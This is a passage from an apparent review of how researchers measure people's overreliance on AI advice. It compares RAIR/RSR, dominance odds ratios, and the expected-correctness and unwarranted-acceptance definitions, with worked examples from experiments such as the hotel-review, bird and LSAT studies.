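The restated measures are the wrong-output definition and its counterpart for correct outputs, so they share its advantage of not requiring a first answer. However, researchers can't compare a "correct self-reliance" figure in one report with a relative self-reliance (RSR) figure in another, even though Microsoft credits its measures to Schemmer and colleagues.

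### Highlighted words and hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measure in an online experiment on whether explaining an AI's advice helps people rely on it appropriately. They asked 200 people recruited through Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from an existing collection in which crowd workers had written the fakes, so the right answers were known.

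After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant classified 16 reviews without feedback. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's classification and could then change their answer. Half the participants saw only the AI's classification, while the others also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted according to the size and direction of their effect. The model was 86% accurate in testing, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of their basic pay.

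Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, but not significantly. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR noticeably.

They also take the high RSR in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates together suggest that these participants were reluctant to change their minds and hardly any more willing when the AI was right. Participants switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 28% of cases (RSR 71.87%) and to its right answer in about 30% (RAIR 29.59%). With highlighting, the figures were about 31% and 39%, so those participants were somewhat more discriminating.

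The task may be part of the reason. Participants' unaided first answers were right only about 55% of the time, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people need some knowledge of a subject to tell good advice from bad. Neither group met the standard of outperforming both the person and the AI alone. Accuracy fell from 55.50% to 53.94% without highlighting and rose from 53.85% to 56.30% with it, but neither change was significant.

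A later experiment with the same collection of reviews and a similar interface did not find the same benefit. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 people to judge 24 reviews each. Some saw only the AI's advice, some saw highlighted words, and others saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Participants worked under three kinds of pressure: a bonus for each right answer, the same bonus with a larger deduction for each wrong answer, or a bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

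With the ordinary bonus, highlighting lowered relative AI reliance (RAIR), whereas Schemmer and colleagues had found that highlighting raised it. Haduong and Smith offer no firm explanation for the difference. Under the same bonus, ChatGPT's explanations raised both RAIR and relative self-reliance (RSR), but the time limit significantly reduced both among people who saw those explanations. In a statistical model covering all the conditions, explanations were associated with lower RSR and had no clear effect on RAIR. It is not obvious why ChatGPT's explanations helped at all, since ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict.

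### Examples and bird species

An experiment on identifying birds shows more clearly why it helps to report two rates. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to four groups. The first group saw the AI's suggestion with no explanation. The second was also shown the parts of the picture that had influenced the suggestion, the third two similar pictures from the AI's training data, and the fourth similar pictures with the influential parts highlighted.

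Each participant named the species in 12 photographs with the help of reference images, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12. The researchers told participants only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person doing the task.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Gain in accuracy, first to final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
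| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, had a higher RAIR than people who saw only highlighting. They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, though Casolin and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

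Participants who saw similar pictures took up the AI's correct suggestions about 8 points more often than those who saw no explanation, but they also gave up correct answers of their own about 9 points more often. The accuracy figures don't show these changes, because both groups improved by almost the same amount, 7.3 points with the pictures and 7.2 with no explanation. The pictures seem to have made the AI more persuasive without making people better at judging when it was right.

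Casolin and colleagues also asked whether people rely on an AI more appropriately when its explanations are easier to understand. In another part of the study, participants tried to guess the AI's suggestion from its explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, those who saw good examples guessed its suggestion correctly 33.6 points more often than those who saw good highlighting. But people can understand an AI's suggestion without noticing that it is wrong, and the researchers warn that good examples may mislead people into accepting errors.

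Casolin and colleagues also changed how RAIR and RSR are calculated. Schemmer and colleagues had pooled all participants' cases, which gives more weight to anyone who contributes more cases. Suppose Ana and Ben each make one mistake on which the AI is right. Ana keeps her wrong answer and Ben switches, so the pooled RAIR is 1/2. If Ben had made two such mistakes and switched both times, the pooled RAIR would be 2/3, although neither person's own rate would have changed. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate each person's rates and average them, which gives 1/2 in both cases.

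Averaging participants' rates is complicated by those who never disagree with the AI. They have no cases to score, so both their rates are 0 divided by 0. Casolin and colleagues assign them 50% on both, to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. Participants' first answers were right about 60% of the time, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, each participant would have had only about three cases for each rate. One lucky guess could then move a participant's RAIR by a third. Group averages are steadier, but rates based on so few cases are a poor measure of any one participant's reliance.

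### Dominance and faulty explanations

Cabitza and colleagues proposed a rival way of scoring the eight combinations in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023). They were interested in dominance, the influence that a technology exerts over a person's final decision, whether it helps or harms. Their scheme, as Casolin and colleagues set it out, gives all eight combinations a label with two parts. "Beneficial" means that the final answer was right and "detrimental" that it was wrong. The other part describes what the person did:

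- "reliance" if she and the AI agreed and she kept the answer;
- "under-reliance" if they agreed and she then changed it;
- "self-reliance" if they disagreed and she kept her own answer;
- "over-reliance" if they disagreed and she switched.

A person who corrects her mistake by taking the AI's advice has therefore shown "beneficial over-reliance". The term sounds odd because overreliance is always a fault in the other definitions. Here "over-reliance" describes the direction of the AI's influence, and a separate word, such as "beneficial", describes the outcome.

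Cabitza and colleagues measure harmful resistance to the AI and harmful influence by the AI with odds ratios:

$$\text{Detrimental algorithmic aversion} = \frac{DSR}{N-DSR} \times \frac{N-BOR}{BOR}$$

$$\text{Automation bias} = \frac{DOR}{N-DOR} \times \frac{N-BSR}{BSR}$$

$N$ is the total number of cases. $DSR$ and $BSR$ count the cases of detrimental and beneficial self-reliance, and $DOR$ and $BOR$ count the cases of detrimental and beneficial over-reliance. In the hundred-question example, detrimental algorithmic aversion is (6/94) × (76/24), or about 0.20. A value below 1 means the AI more often led the user to correct a mistake than failed to. Automation bias is (6/94) × (96/4), or about 1.53. A value above 1 means the AI more often led the user to abandon a right answer than failed to.

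Casolin and colleagues argue that these ratios measure the same effects as RAIR and RSR, and they chose RAIR and RSR for their own study because the two rates are easier to interpret. An odds ratio of 1 corresponds to a rate of 50%, but the measures do not match exactly elsewhere because the odds ratios include $N$. If the user answered another hundred questions on which she and the AI were both right, her RAIR would remain 0.80, but her detrimental algorithmic aversion would rise from 0.20 to about 0.23. That increase seems hard to justify, since she and the AI agreed on all the added questions.

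The labels cover more cases than the formulas. When a user and an AI make the same mistake, the case counts as "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues record nothing. These cases enter the odds ratios only through $N$, so a researcher who wants to use them has to report them separately.

Cabitza and colleagues applied their ratios to four of their earlier studies. Casolin and colleagues report that Cabitza's team found more harmful influence when the AI explained its advice than when it did not, and mixed evidence on whether explanations increased the AI's helpful influence.

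The eight combinations also ignore whether the explanation is correct, even though right advice can come with a wrong explanation and vice versa. Raees and Papangelis describe how Morrison and colleagues extended RAIR and RSR to cover the correctness of the explanation, which turns the eight combinations into sixteen. The extension suits language model assistants, which usually explain their answers. An assistant might correctly tell a shopkeeper that she has to register for a tax but cite a repealed rule. If she finds that the rule no longer exists and rejects the advice, RAIR counts this as under-reliance. Taking the explanation into account at least shows that the wrong citation misled her.

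Morrison and colleagues also used bird photographs, and varied the participants' expertise and how assertive the advice was. Casolin and colleagues report that examples conflicting with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive, and that experts were more easily misled than others when sound examples accompanied a wrong suggestion. Someone who checks the explanation and finds nothing wrong may then trust the advice too much.

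### How researchers divide between the measures

In a 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis sort 22 studies into three views. Ten studies take what they call the traditional view, which is the wrong-output definition, ten take the relative view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two take the dominance view. The relative view dates only from 2023, so it has spread quickly. The traditional view is more common in the earlier studies.

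These numbers don't describe research on AI advice as a whole, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, which can't show whether reliance was appropriate. The two groups of studies also overlap. Thirteen of the 22 studies reported an over-reliance measure and ten reported RAIR, so at least one reported both. Nine reported RSR, so at least one reported RAIR without RSR. In that study, a participant who accepted all the advice would have received a perfect RAIR score.

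Raees and Papangelis call for a common framework and suggest building it around cases where either the user's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. This would favour RAIR and RSR. They also note that most of this research uses classification tasks with fixed right answers, and that 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers. Generative AI, they add, may need different measures.

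### RAIR and RSR for assistants

Measuring RAIR and RSR for a language model assistant requires users to answer before they see the assistant's answer, and many users don't have an answer of their own at that point. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for one changes the task, and earlier research suggests that it may reduce overreliance. People may also anchor on their first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues think could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. A user who goes straight to the assistant would probably be less resistant to its mistakes than a participant who had to answer first.

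Schemmer and colleagues suggest simulating the first answer instead, using a model built from the answers of people who did the same tasks without AI. This might work for a standard mathematics exercise that thousands of students have attempted. If 40% of them get it right unaided, a researcher can estimate how often an assistant corrects mistakes in a class, but she wouldn't know what a particular student would have written. Other people's unaided attempts would be little help for a cover letter about someone's own career.

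Both rates also require a known truth and answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a developer writes a function that fails only in leap years, and the assistant offers a version that handles leap years but gets time zones wrong. If any fault makes a function wrong, both versions are wrong. If she combines them into one that works, she has used the assistant well, but the measures exclude the case because her first answer and the AI's were both wrong. They also exclude it if she replaces her version with the assistant's faulty one.

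The rule for excluding cases works less well for open questions than for yes-or-no ones. With only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so it is reasonable to treat the AI as merely confirming the person's answer. With more possible answers, they can give different wrong ones. A student may think a treaty dates from 1912, read the assistant's answer of 1921, and change her essay, although the right date is 1919. The assistant clearly influenced her, but her case doesn't count toward either rate.

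Confirmation can also do harm without changing anyone's answer. A man with chest pain may believe he has indigestion, tell an assistant so, and cancel his doctor's appointment when it agrees. His first and final answers are the same, but he might have kept the appointment without the reassurance. RAIR and RSR don't capture this harm. The omission matters more for language models than for the hotel-review classifier, because language models tend to adapt their answers to views that users have expressed, whereas the classifier had no access to participants' views. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before and after the advice, and a researcher could use such ratings to detect false reassurance, but neither measure includes them.

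Finally, both rates depend partly on luck. Suppose an experimenter had asked the tenant who never looked at her lease to choose between one month's notice and two before she consulted the assistant. If she had guessed one month and then switched to the assistant's correct answer of two, her case would have counted as correct AI reliance. If she had guessed two months, it would have been left out. Her neighbour, whose assistant wrongly told him one month, would have over-relied if he had guessed two and switched, but his case would have been left out if he had guessed one. Neither of them opened the lease, yet they could be classified as relying correctly, over-relying or not be scored at all, depending on their guesses and what their assistants told them.

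Such luck would even out over many questions. But the tenant sent only one letter, and one case isn't enough to tell a lucky switch from a well-judged one.

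## Judging by what could be expected at the time

Under the expected-correctness definition, a person overrelies on an AI when she relies on it more than the information available at the time justifies, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. This keeps luck from affecting the judgment.

### Outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) drew the distinction behind this definition while examining why explanations of an AI's advice so rarely improve people's decisions. It argues that researchers were using "appropriate reliance" to mean two different things. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's recommendation when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. The wrong-output definition uses this standard. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepts the recommendation when the AI can be expected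 to perform better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

They object to grading by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known, so a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world but has bad luck is judged to have chosen badly. Second, identical decisions can receive opposite verdicts. For example, an AI might predict that the applicants in two loan applications with exactly the same details are both unlikely to default. If a loan officer follows the AI both times, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, she is judged to have relied appropriately once and over-relied once, although she could not have told the applications apart.

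Their main example is a person who has been right 60% of the time at a task and has an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should take the AI's. On 100,000 questions, she would make about 40,000 mistakes on her own and about one by following the AI. Under outcome grading, her reliance is inappropriate on that one question, and Liao's conditional rate puts her overreliance at 100%, but she did nothing wrong by the strategy-graded standard.

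The gap in this example is so wide that she hardly needs any other information. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the details of each question would matter more. Fok and Weld list several things on which the expectation could rest:

- the past record of the person and the AI, and nothing else;
- the record and the details of the case, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it can fail there;
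- the record and the recommendation itself, so that someone whose AI hardly ever gives a false positive accepts its positive results and examines only the negative ones;
- the record and the AI's explanation, which they think rarely adds anything unless it lets the person verify the answer.

Suppose that 80 of a photographer's next 100 pictures are of ordinary scenes and 20 are of snow. The camera exposes 90% of the ordinary scenes and 30% of the snow scenes correctly, while she gets 75% of the ordinary scenes and 70% of the snow scenes right. Based on overall accuracy, she should always let the camera set the exposure, since it gets 78 pictures right and she gets 74. If she takes over only for snow, 86 are right. Eight of the 14 failures are then ordinary scenes that the camera got wrong. The wrong-output definition counts those eight as overreliance, even though nothing about the scenes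 gave her a reason to step in.

Another of Fok and Weld's examples is less convincing. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but explains its answers so well that both can always tell when it is right. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Fok and Weld object that outcome grading gives both of them nearly perfect marks despite the difference in results. But strategy grading does too, since both follow the AI exactly when they should expect it to do better. The example instead supports measuring performance as well as reliance, and Fok and Weld do say that overall performance is the better objective for evaluating a human-AI team.

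Their definition also leaves unclear whose expectation counts. They warn that a team's performance may drop if the person's estimates of her own and the AI's accuracy are poor, which suggests that she could follow the strategy using a false estimate. Someone who believed for no good reason that an assistant never makes mistakes would then count as relying on it appropriately every time. To rule this out, the definition needs a standard that does not depend on what she believes.

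### A rational decision-maker as the standard

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take such a standard from statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. In their framework, a decision-maker sees answers from two recommenders, a person answering alone and an AI, and adopts one. The decision-maker is often the same person who answered alone.

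They define the reliance level as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the two answers differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final answer, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's and $y^{H}$ is the person's own. If the final answer is always one of these two, the reliance level in a set of data is the switch fraction. They add a benchmark for appropriate reliance, the reliance level $\gamma^r$ of a rational decision-maker. She knows how the person's and the AI's answers relate to the truth across all the cases in the study. She uses everything the present case reveals to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, then adopts the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is above $\gamma^r$ and under-relies if it is below.

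The payoff matters because some mistakes are worse than others. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella, but it doesn't rain. Researchers should judge her choice by whether it was the best one given the forecast, not by whether it rained. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1 and getting soaked as a loss of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected loss of 3, so she should take it even though it probably won't rain. For the same reason, a walker should not eat a mushroom that an app correctly calls "probably edible". Fok and Weld describe the best strategy as relying on whoever is most likely to be right, which works only if all mistakes are about equally bad.

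Guo and colleagues compare people's results with three reference scores:

- the rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is what a decision-maker can expect from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better;
- the rational benchmark, $R$, is what the rational decision-maker can expect when she chooses case by case;
- the mis-reliant rational benchmark, $R^m$, is the best expected score at the reliance level that the real person showed.

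In the camera example, the baseline is 78 and the benchmark is 86 if she can judge only by the type of scene. The difference between them, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the most that a person and an AI can gain from choosing well between their answers. To find the mis-reliant benchmark, a researcher ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be, then accepts the AI's answers from the top of the list until the number accepted matches the real person's.

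With $B$ for the person's actual performance, the shortfall from the benchmark splits into two parts:

$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure both in payoffs because the reliance level alone can mislead. If a person and the AI are both guessing, she can expect the same poor score whether she follows it always, never or half the time. Departing from the "right" level would then look like a fault even though it would not lower her expected score.

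### How accepted errors can mislead

Guo and colleagues started from a contradiction they saw in research that used the wrong-output definition. In many experiments, people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that they under-rely on the AI, since they would have done better by following it more. Yet when researchers apply that definition to such results, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting the AI's wrong answers, which counts as overreliance.

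The user who answered a hundred questions in the previous section fits this pattern, since her 78 right answers fall between the 60 she would get alone and the AI's 80. Accepting every output would have raised her score to 80, though it would also have raised her overreliance to 100%. Her errors suggest instead that she should rely on the AI less, since most of them were wrong outputs she accepted.

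A person can accept some answers she should have rejected and reject others she should have accepted, so "contradiction" is perhaps too strong a word. Researchers go wrong when they treat the number of accepted errors as a sign that people should follow the AI less often. Even someone using the best possible strategy will accept some errors, and the more often the AI is right, the larger the share of her mistakes that will be accepted errors.

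According to Guo and colleagues, the usual definition fails to separate two things a person has to get right: her general belief about how often the AI is correct, and her choice in a particular case once she has seen it. Mistaking one kind of error for the other leads to the wrong remedy. If her belief is wrong, telling her the AI's accuracy may help. If she knows the accuracy and still chooses badly, she may need a reason to think harder or a better display of the information.

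In the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the same case against counting "incorrect switches" after the event. A judge or doctor may rightly trust her own opinion because it is more likely to be correct, and still turn out to be wrong. They conclude that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information she had. This support is not quite independent, because Jessica Hullman, one of the paper's more than thirty authors, is also an author of the framework and of the paper with the umbrella.

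Researchers still judge reliance by outcome. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, says that how carefully lawyers check an output should depend on the task and the tool, a standard based on what they could expect at the time. But it measures appropriate reliance by how often they accept correct output and catch incorrect output.

### The hundred questions under two assumptions

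The user chose the AI's answer in 30 of her 40 disagreements with it, so her reliance level is 0.75. Whether that is too high depends on what she could have learned from the questions.

Suppose that each question contains enough information for an ideal reader to see who is right. The rational decision-maker then chooses the AI on the 30 disagreements where it is right and the person on the other ten. Her reliance level is also 0.75, but she scores 90. The user therefore relies on the AI at the right rate but scores 12 points lower. The whole gap is discrimination loss, because the user accepted six wrong AI answers and rejected six right ones.

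Now suppose that the rational decision-maker can distinguish only the 30 questions on which the user followed the AI from the ten on which she did not. The AI is right on 24 of the 30 and six of the ten. Following it is the better choice in both groups, so the rational level is 1. The user under-relies and loses two points as a result. She has no discrimination loss, because someone who had to reject the AI ten times could do no better than reject it on those ten questions.

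| | Questions show who is right | Questions show only what her choices reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 90 | 80 |
| Rational reliance level | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark at 0.75 | 90 | 78 |
| Her score | 78 | 78 |
| Points lost through reliance | 0 | 2 |
| Points lost through discrimination | 12 | 0 |

The table gives losses in points because the official formulas divide by $\Delta$, which can be zero. In the first case, $\Delta$ is 10 and the discrimination loss is 1.2. In the second, $\Delta$ is zero because choosing case by case gains nothing over always following the AI, so the official losses are undefined.

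She does not over-rely in either case, but the wrong-output definition puts her overreliance at 80% and Schemmer and colleagues' definition puts it at 60%. Under the first assumption, she needs to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes, while under the second, she can't get better at that with what she has and should accept all of the AI's answers.

### Three experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data from three well-known experiments. The most striking result came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation for that answer, explanations for the AI's top two answers, or a display that switched between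 these two formats.

Bansal and colleagues found that people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but that explanations brought no further improvement. They suspected overreliance, because explanations had helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues agree that participants in every condition followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but found that this lowered their scores very little. A perfect judge who had to follow the AI as often as participants did (the mis-reliant benchmark) would have scored nearly as well as one free to choose how often to follow it (the rational benchmark). Most of the large gap between participants and the rational benchmark came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

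Following an AI somewhat too often can do little harm, because the extra cases may be ones where it hardly matters whom one follows. On a question with four options, for instance, the person and the AI can choose different wrong answers, so the person is wrong either way. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to be right and when it is likely to be wrong, and that adjusting people's overall trust in it would help less.

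This conclusion depends partly on how they estimated the benchmark. The cases were so varied that few were near repeats of each other, and the main analysis treats the collected data as the full distribution of cases and outcomes. An ideal decision-maker who meets a unique case then effectively knows how it turned out. That overstates what anyone could have achieved and, as in the hundred-question example, tends to shift the blame for losses from reliance to discrimination. They therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate of the benchmark. Discrimination was still the main source of loss, so the finding doesn't seem to rest on hindsight alone.

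The second reanalysis used a 2019 experiment in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People did best when they saw the AI's verdict together with its accuracy. But the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it worked better than almost everything they did, and even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from their opinions. Guo and colleagues therefore consider the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and an AI can do better together than either alone.

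They also found that people who saw the accuracy figure had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but less discrimination loss. They take this as a sign that the figure helped people see when the AI was the better judge. But the figure was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could have helped with that. The people who saw it also followed the AI most often, and that alone can reduce discrimination loss. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because she never chooses between cases.

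The third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Half saw the AI's assessment together with the defendant's profile, and the others made their own prediction before seeing the assessment. The original paper reported no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the right level without making them better at choosing when to follow it. This fits the earlier concern that requiring a first answer, as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do, changes how people rely on the AI.

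*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found a similar pattern when it estimated how much of the useful information in a set of cases different decisions captured. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of it, and people's unaided decisions captured about 15%. People who could see the AI's predictions captured only about 30%, less than half of what they would have captured by copying the AI.

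In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice based on several kinds of input. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of input, explanations, or both. The share of decisions with appropriate reliance, graded by outcome, was 61.8% with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions. However, the conditions differed only in how often people followed the AI. Participants became no better at telling correct advice from flawed advice, so the higher share is not evidence of better judgement.

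An outcome-graded score can rise in this way whenever the AI is usually right. Suppose it is right on 70 of 100 cases and someone follows it 60% of the time at random. She will accept 42 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, which makes 54 appropriate decisions. If she follows it 80% of the time, still at random, she will accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, and the total rises to 62.

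### Counting the same evidence twice

One reason why people may discriminate badly is that they misjudge how much the AI adds to what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of an AI's help into the value of the new information it brings and a penalty for how the person uses it. If $H$ stands for what the person knows, $A$ for the AI's signal and $v$ for the value of information used in the best possible way, the value the AI adds is

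$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

The AI makes decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than this added value. The analysis focuses on people who treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts they have already taken into account. For example, a doctor who thinks a disease is as likely as not sees a test result that favours it by four to one. She should now put the probability at 80%. If an AI that has read only the same test says the patient has the disease, she has learned nothing new. But if she counts its opinion as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds become sixteen to one and her estimate rises to 94%.

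In their model, an AI that has little information in common with the person helps her even if she makes this mistake. When they have more in common, a weak AI can leave her worse off than having no AI. These are mathematical results about an idealised decision-maker, and they don't establish how much information real people have in common with an assistant.

The doctor over-relies under the expected-correctness definition because she gives the AI's opinion more weight than the information justifies. Her reliance level doesn't show this, since it covers only cases where they disagree, and she and the AI agreed from the start. The broad definition therefore includes cases of false reassurance that its main measure leaves out.

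### How much information to assume

The two readings of the hundred questions show the most obvious weakness of this approach, which is that a researcher can change the verdict on the same data by changing what she assumes the user could have known. She might even assume less than the user knew. If she assumed that the questions revealed nothing beyond the overall record, the best expected score at a reliance level of 0.75 would be 75, and the user, with 78, would have scored higher than a supposedly perfect judge. The framework makes sense only if the assumed information includes everything the user used.

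Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because judging whether someone was justified requires specifying what information they had. The advantage of the formal version is that researchers have to state their assumption, so readers can ask how a different one would change the result. In an experiment, researchers can also control much of the information. Hullman and colleagues propose checking whether a rational agent who perfectly understood what participants were given could have worked out the best response. If not, researchers can't attribute poor results to bias. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition to support such a conclusion.

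Their test also limits what the rational benchmark can show about a person. The framework's ideal decision-maker has what Liu and colleagues call "oracle access" to how both sets of answers relate to the truth, which participants usually lack. The ideal decision-maker's score is a fair estimate of what a person and an AI could achieve together, and a design team can use it to see how much room there is for improvement. It is a much harsher standard for a participant who was told nothing about the AI's record. To say that she relied on the AI more than her information justified, a researcher would have to give the ideal decision-maker the same instructions, practice questions and feedback that she had.

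### Judging a rate or a single decision

The reliance level describes a set of decisions, so it can't show whether someone over-relied on one particular answer. It can also hide mistakes that cancel out. On the first reading of the hundred questions, the user replaced six of her own correct answers with wrong ones from the AI. She also rejected six correct answers from the AI, which brought her rate back to the right level. Most people would say that she over-relied in six cases and under-relied in six. Under Guo and colleagues' definition she did neither, and her problem was poor discrimination.

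The framework can also be used to judge single decisions, because the rational decision-maker makes a choice in every case. One could say that a person over-relies whenever she adopts the AI's answer and the rational decision-maker would have kept her own. This is close to Fok and Weld's standard, which applies to each recommendation. It would count the six bad switches as overreliance again and still excuse a well-founded choice that turned out badly. But a researcher would have to know what information was available in each case, whereas judging a reliance level requires only a count of the disagreements and a target to compare it with.

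A rate may be enough for evaluating a product, since a company that wants to know whether its users follow an assistant too often will learn more from a few thousand decisions than from one. The company still has to distinguish how often users follow the assistant from how well they choose when to follow it, as the LSAT experiment shows. If it looked only at how often they followed it, it might add warnings that made them follow it less without improving their choices. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice an intervention aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other too.

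### What users know about an assistant's accuracy

Someone using an assistant at home has no practice questions and no record of its results on their kind of task. *From Process to Evidence* points out that lawyers who want to check an output in proportion to its risk need to know where a tool is strong and weak, task by task. Few users have that information. An assistant may be excellent on contract law in general but unreliable on the rules of one local court.

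The assistant's own answers don't make up for this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. People who read the model's standard explanations were poor at judging how likely an answer was to be correct, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' own confidence tracked their accuracy much more closely, so showing it to users might help.

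But a more recent paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), found that models' confidence in their answers was largely independent of whether the answers were right. In one group of wrong answers, the models assigned almost no confidence to answers that came from the user but up to 60% to their own. The two papers tested different models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but users can't count on a useful reply when they ask an assistant how sure it is.

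The expected-correctness definition still applies when information is poor, because it is based on what the available information justifies. Very little information justifies only modest confidence. A user who knows only that assistants are often right about well-known facts and sometimes invent details has reason to rely on one for the capital of Australia and less reason to rely on it for the page number of a quotation. Neither she nor a researcher can work out an exact reliance level. Outside the laboratory, the definition can identify clear cases at either end, but reasonable people may differ about the wide range in the middle.

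The formal measures also allow her only two options, her own answer or the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this does not suit tasks where the final decision can fall between the two. Checking the AI's answer is often the most important missing option for someone using an assistant.

Suppose a man at a petrol station asks an assistant whether his hired car takes diesel. The assistant is right 99% of the time and he would be guessing, so if those were his only options, he should follow the assistant. But the answer is also printed inside the fuel flap. If the wrong fuel means a repair bill of €2,000, a 1% risk costs him €20 on average, so it is well worth looking at the label. If the assistant were right 99.999% of the time, the expected cost would be two cents, and he might reasonably not bother. Neither Fok and Weld nor Guo and colleagues settle whether the label counts as information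 available to him before he opens the flap.

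## Accepting without good grounds, whatever the outcome

Under the unwarranted-acceptance definition, a person over-relies on an assistant when she accepts an output without adequate grounds, whether or not the output is right. The man at the petrol station could have read the label inside the fuel flap in a few seconds before filling the tank, which counts against him. The tenant and her neighbour both over-relied, because neither opened the lease.

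### Two forms of the definition

Ibrahim and colleagues use two forms of this definition in the same paper. In the introduction, they define overreliance on large language models (LLMs) as "when users rely on LLMs beyond their warranted capabilities". When they count real incidents, they define it as relying on AI systems "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". The first depends on whether the system can do what the user asks of it, and the second on what the user did before accepting the output.

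The two forms can give different results. A baker who multiplies a recipe by twelve on a pocket calculator rarely checks the answer. The calculator can do what he asks, so he doesn't over-rely under the capability form. Under a strict reading of the checking form, he over-relies whenever he doesn't check, which is absurd. Ibrahim and colleagues would probably agree, since they see less reason to worry about people losing mental arithmetic skills to calculators, partly because calculators are so reliable.

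Suppose a traveller asks an assistant with no internet access whether a mountain pass is open today. The assistant has no way to find out, but it says yes. She rings the road authority, which confirms that the pass is open, and she sets off. This might still be overreliance under a literal reading of the capability form, but it is more natural to say she relied on the road authority. "Adequate grounds" covers both the calculator's reliability and the phone call, so it is a better general term than either capability or checking.

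The introduction's definition also mentions accepting incorrect outputs and inappropriately delegating decisions, which brings back the wrong-output definition. But Ibrahim and colleagues later observe that relying heavily on a model and verifying little may signal overreliance even if the usual measures suggest appropriate use. That remark makes sense only if a person can over-rely on a correct answer.

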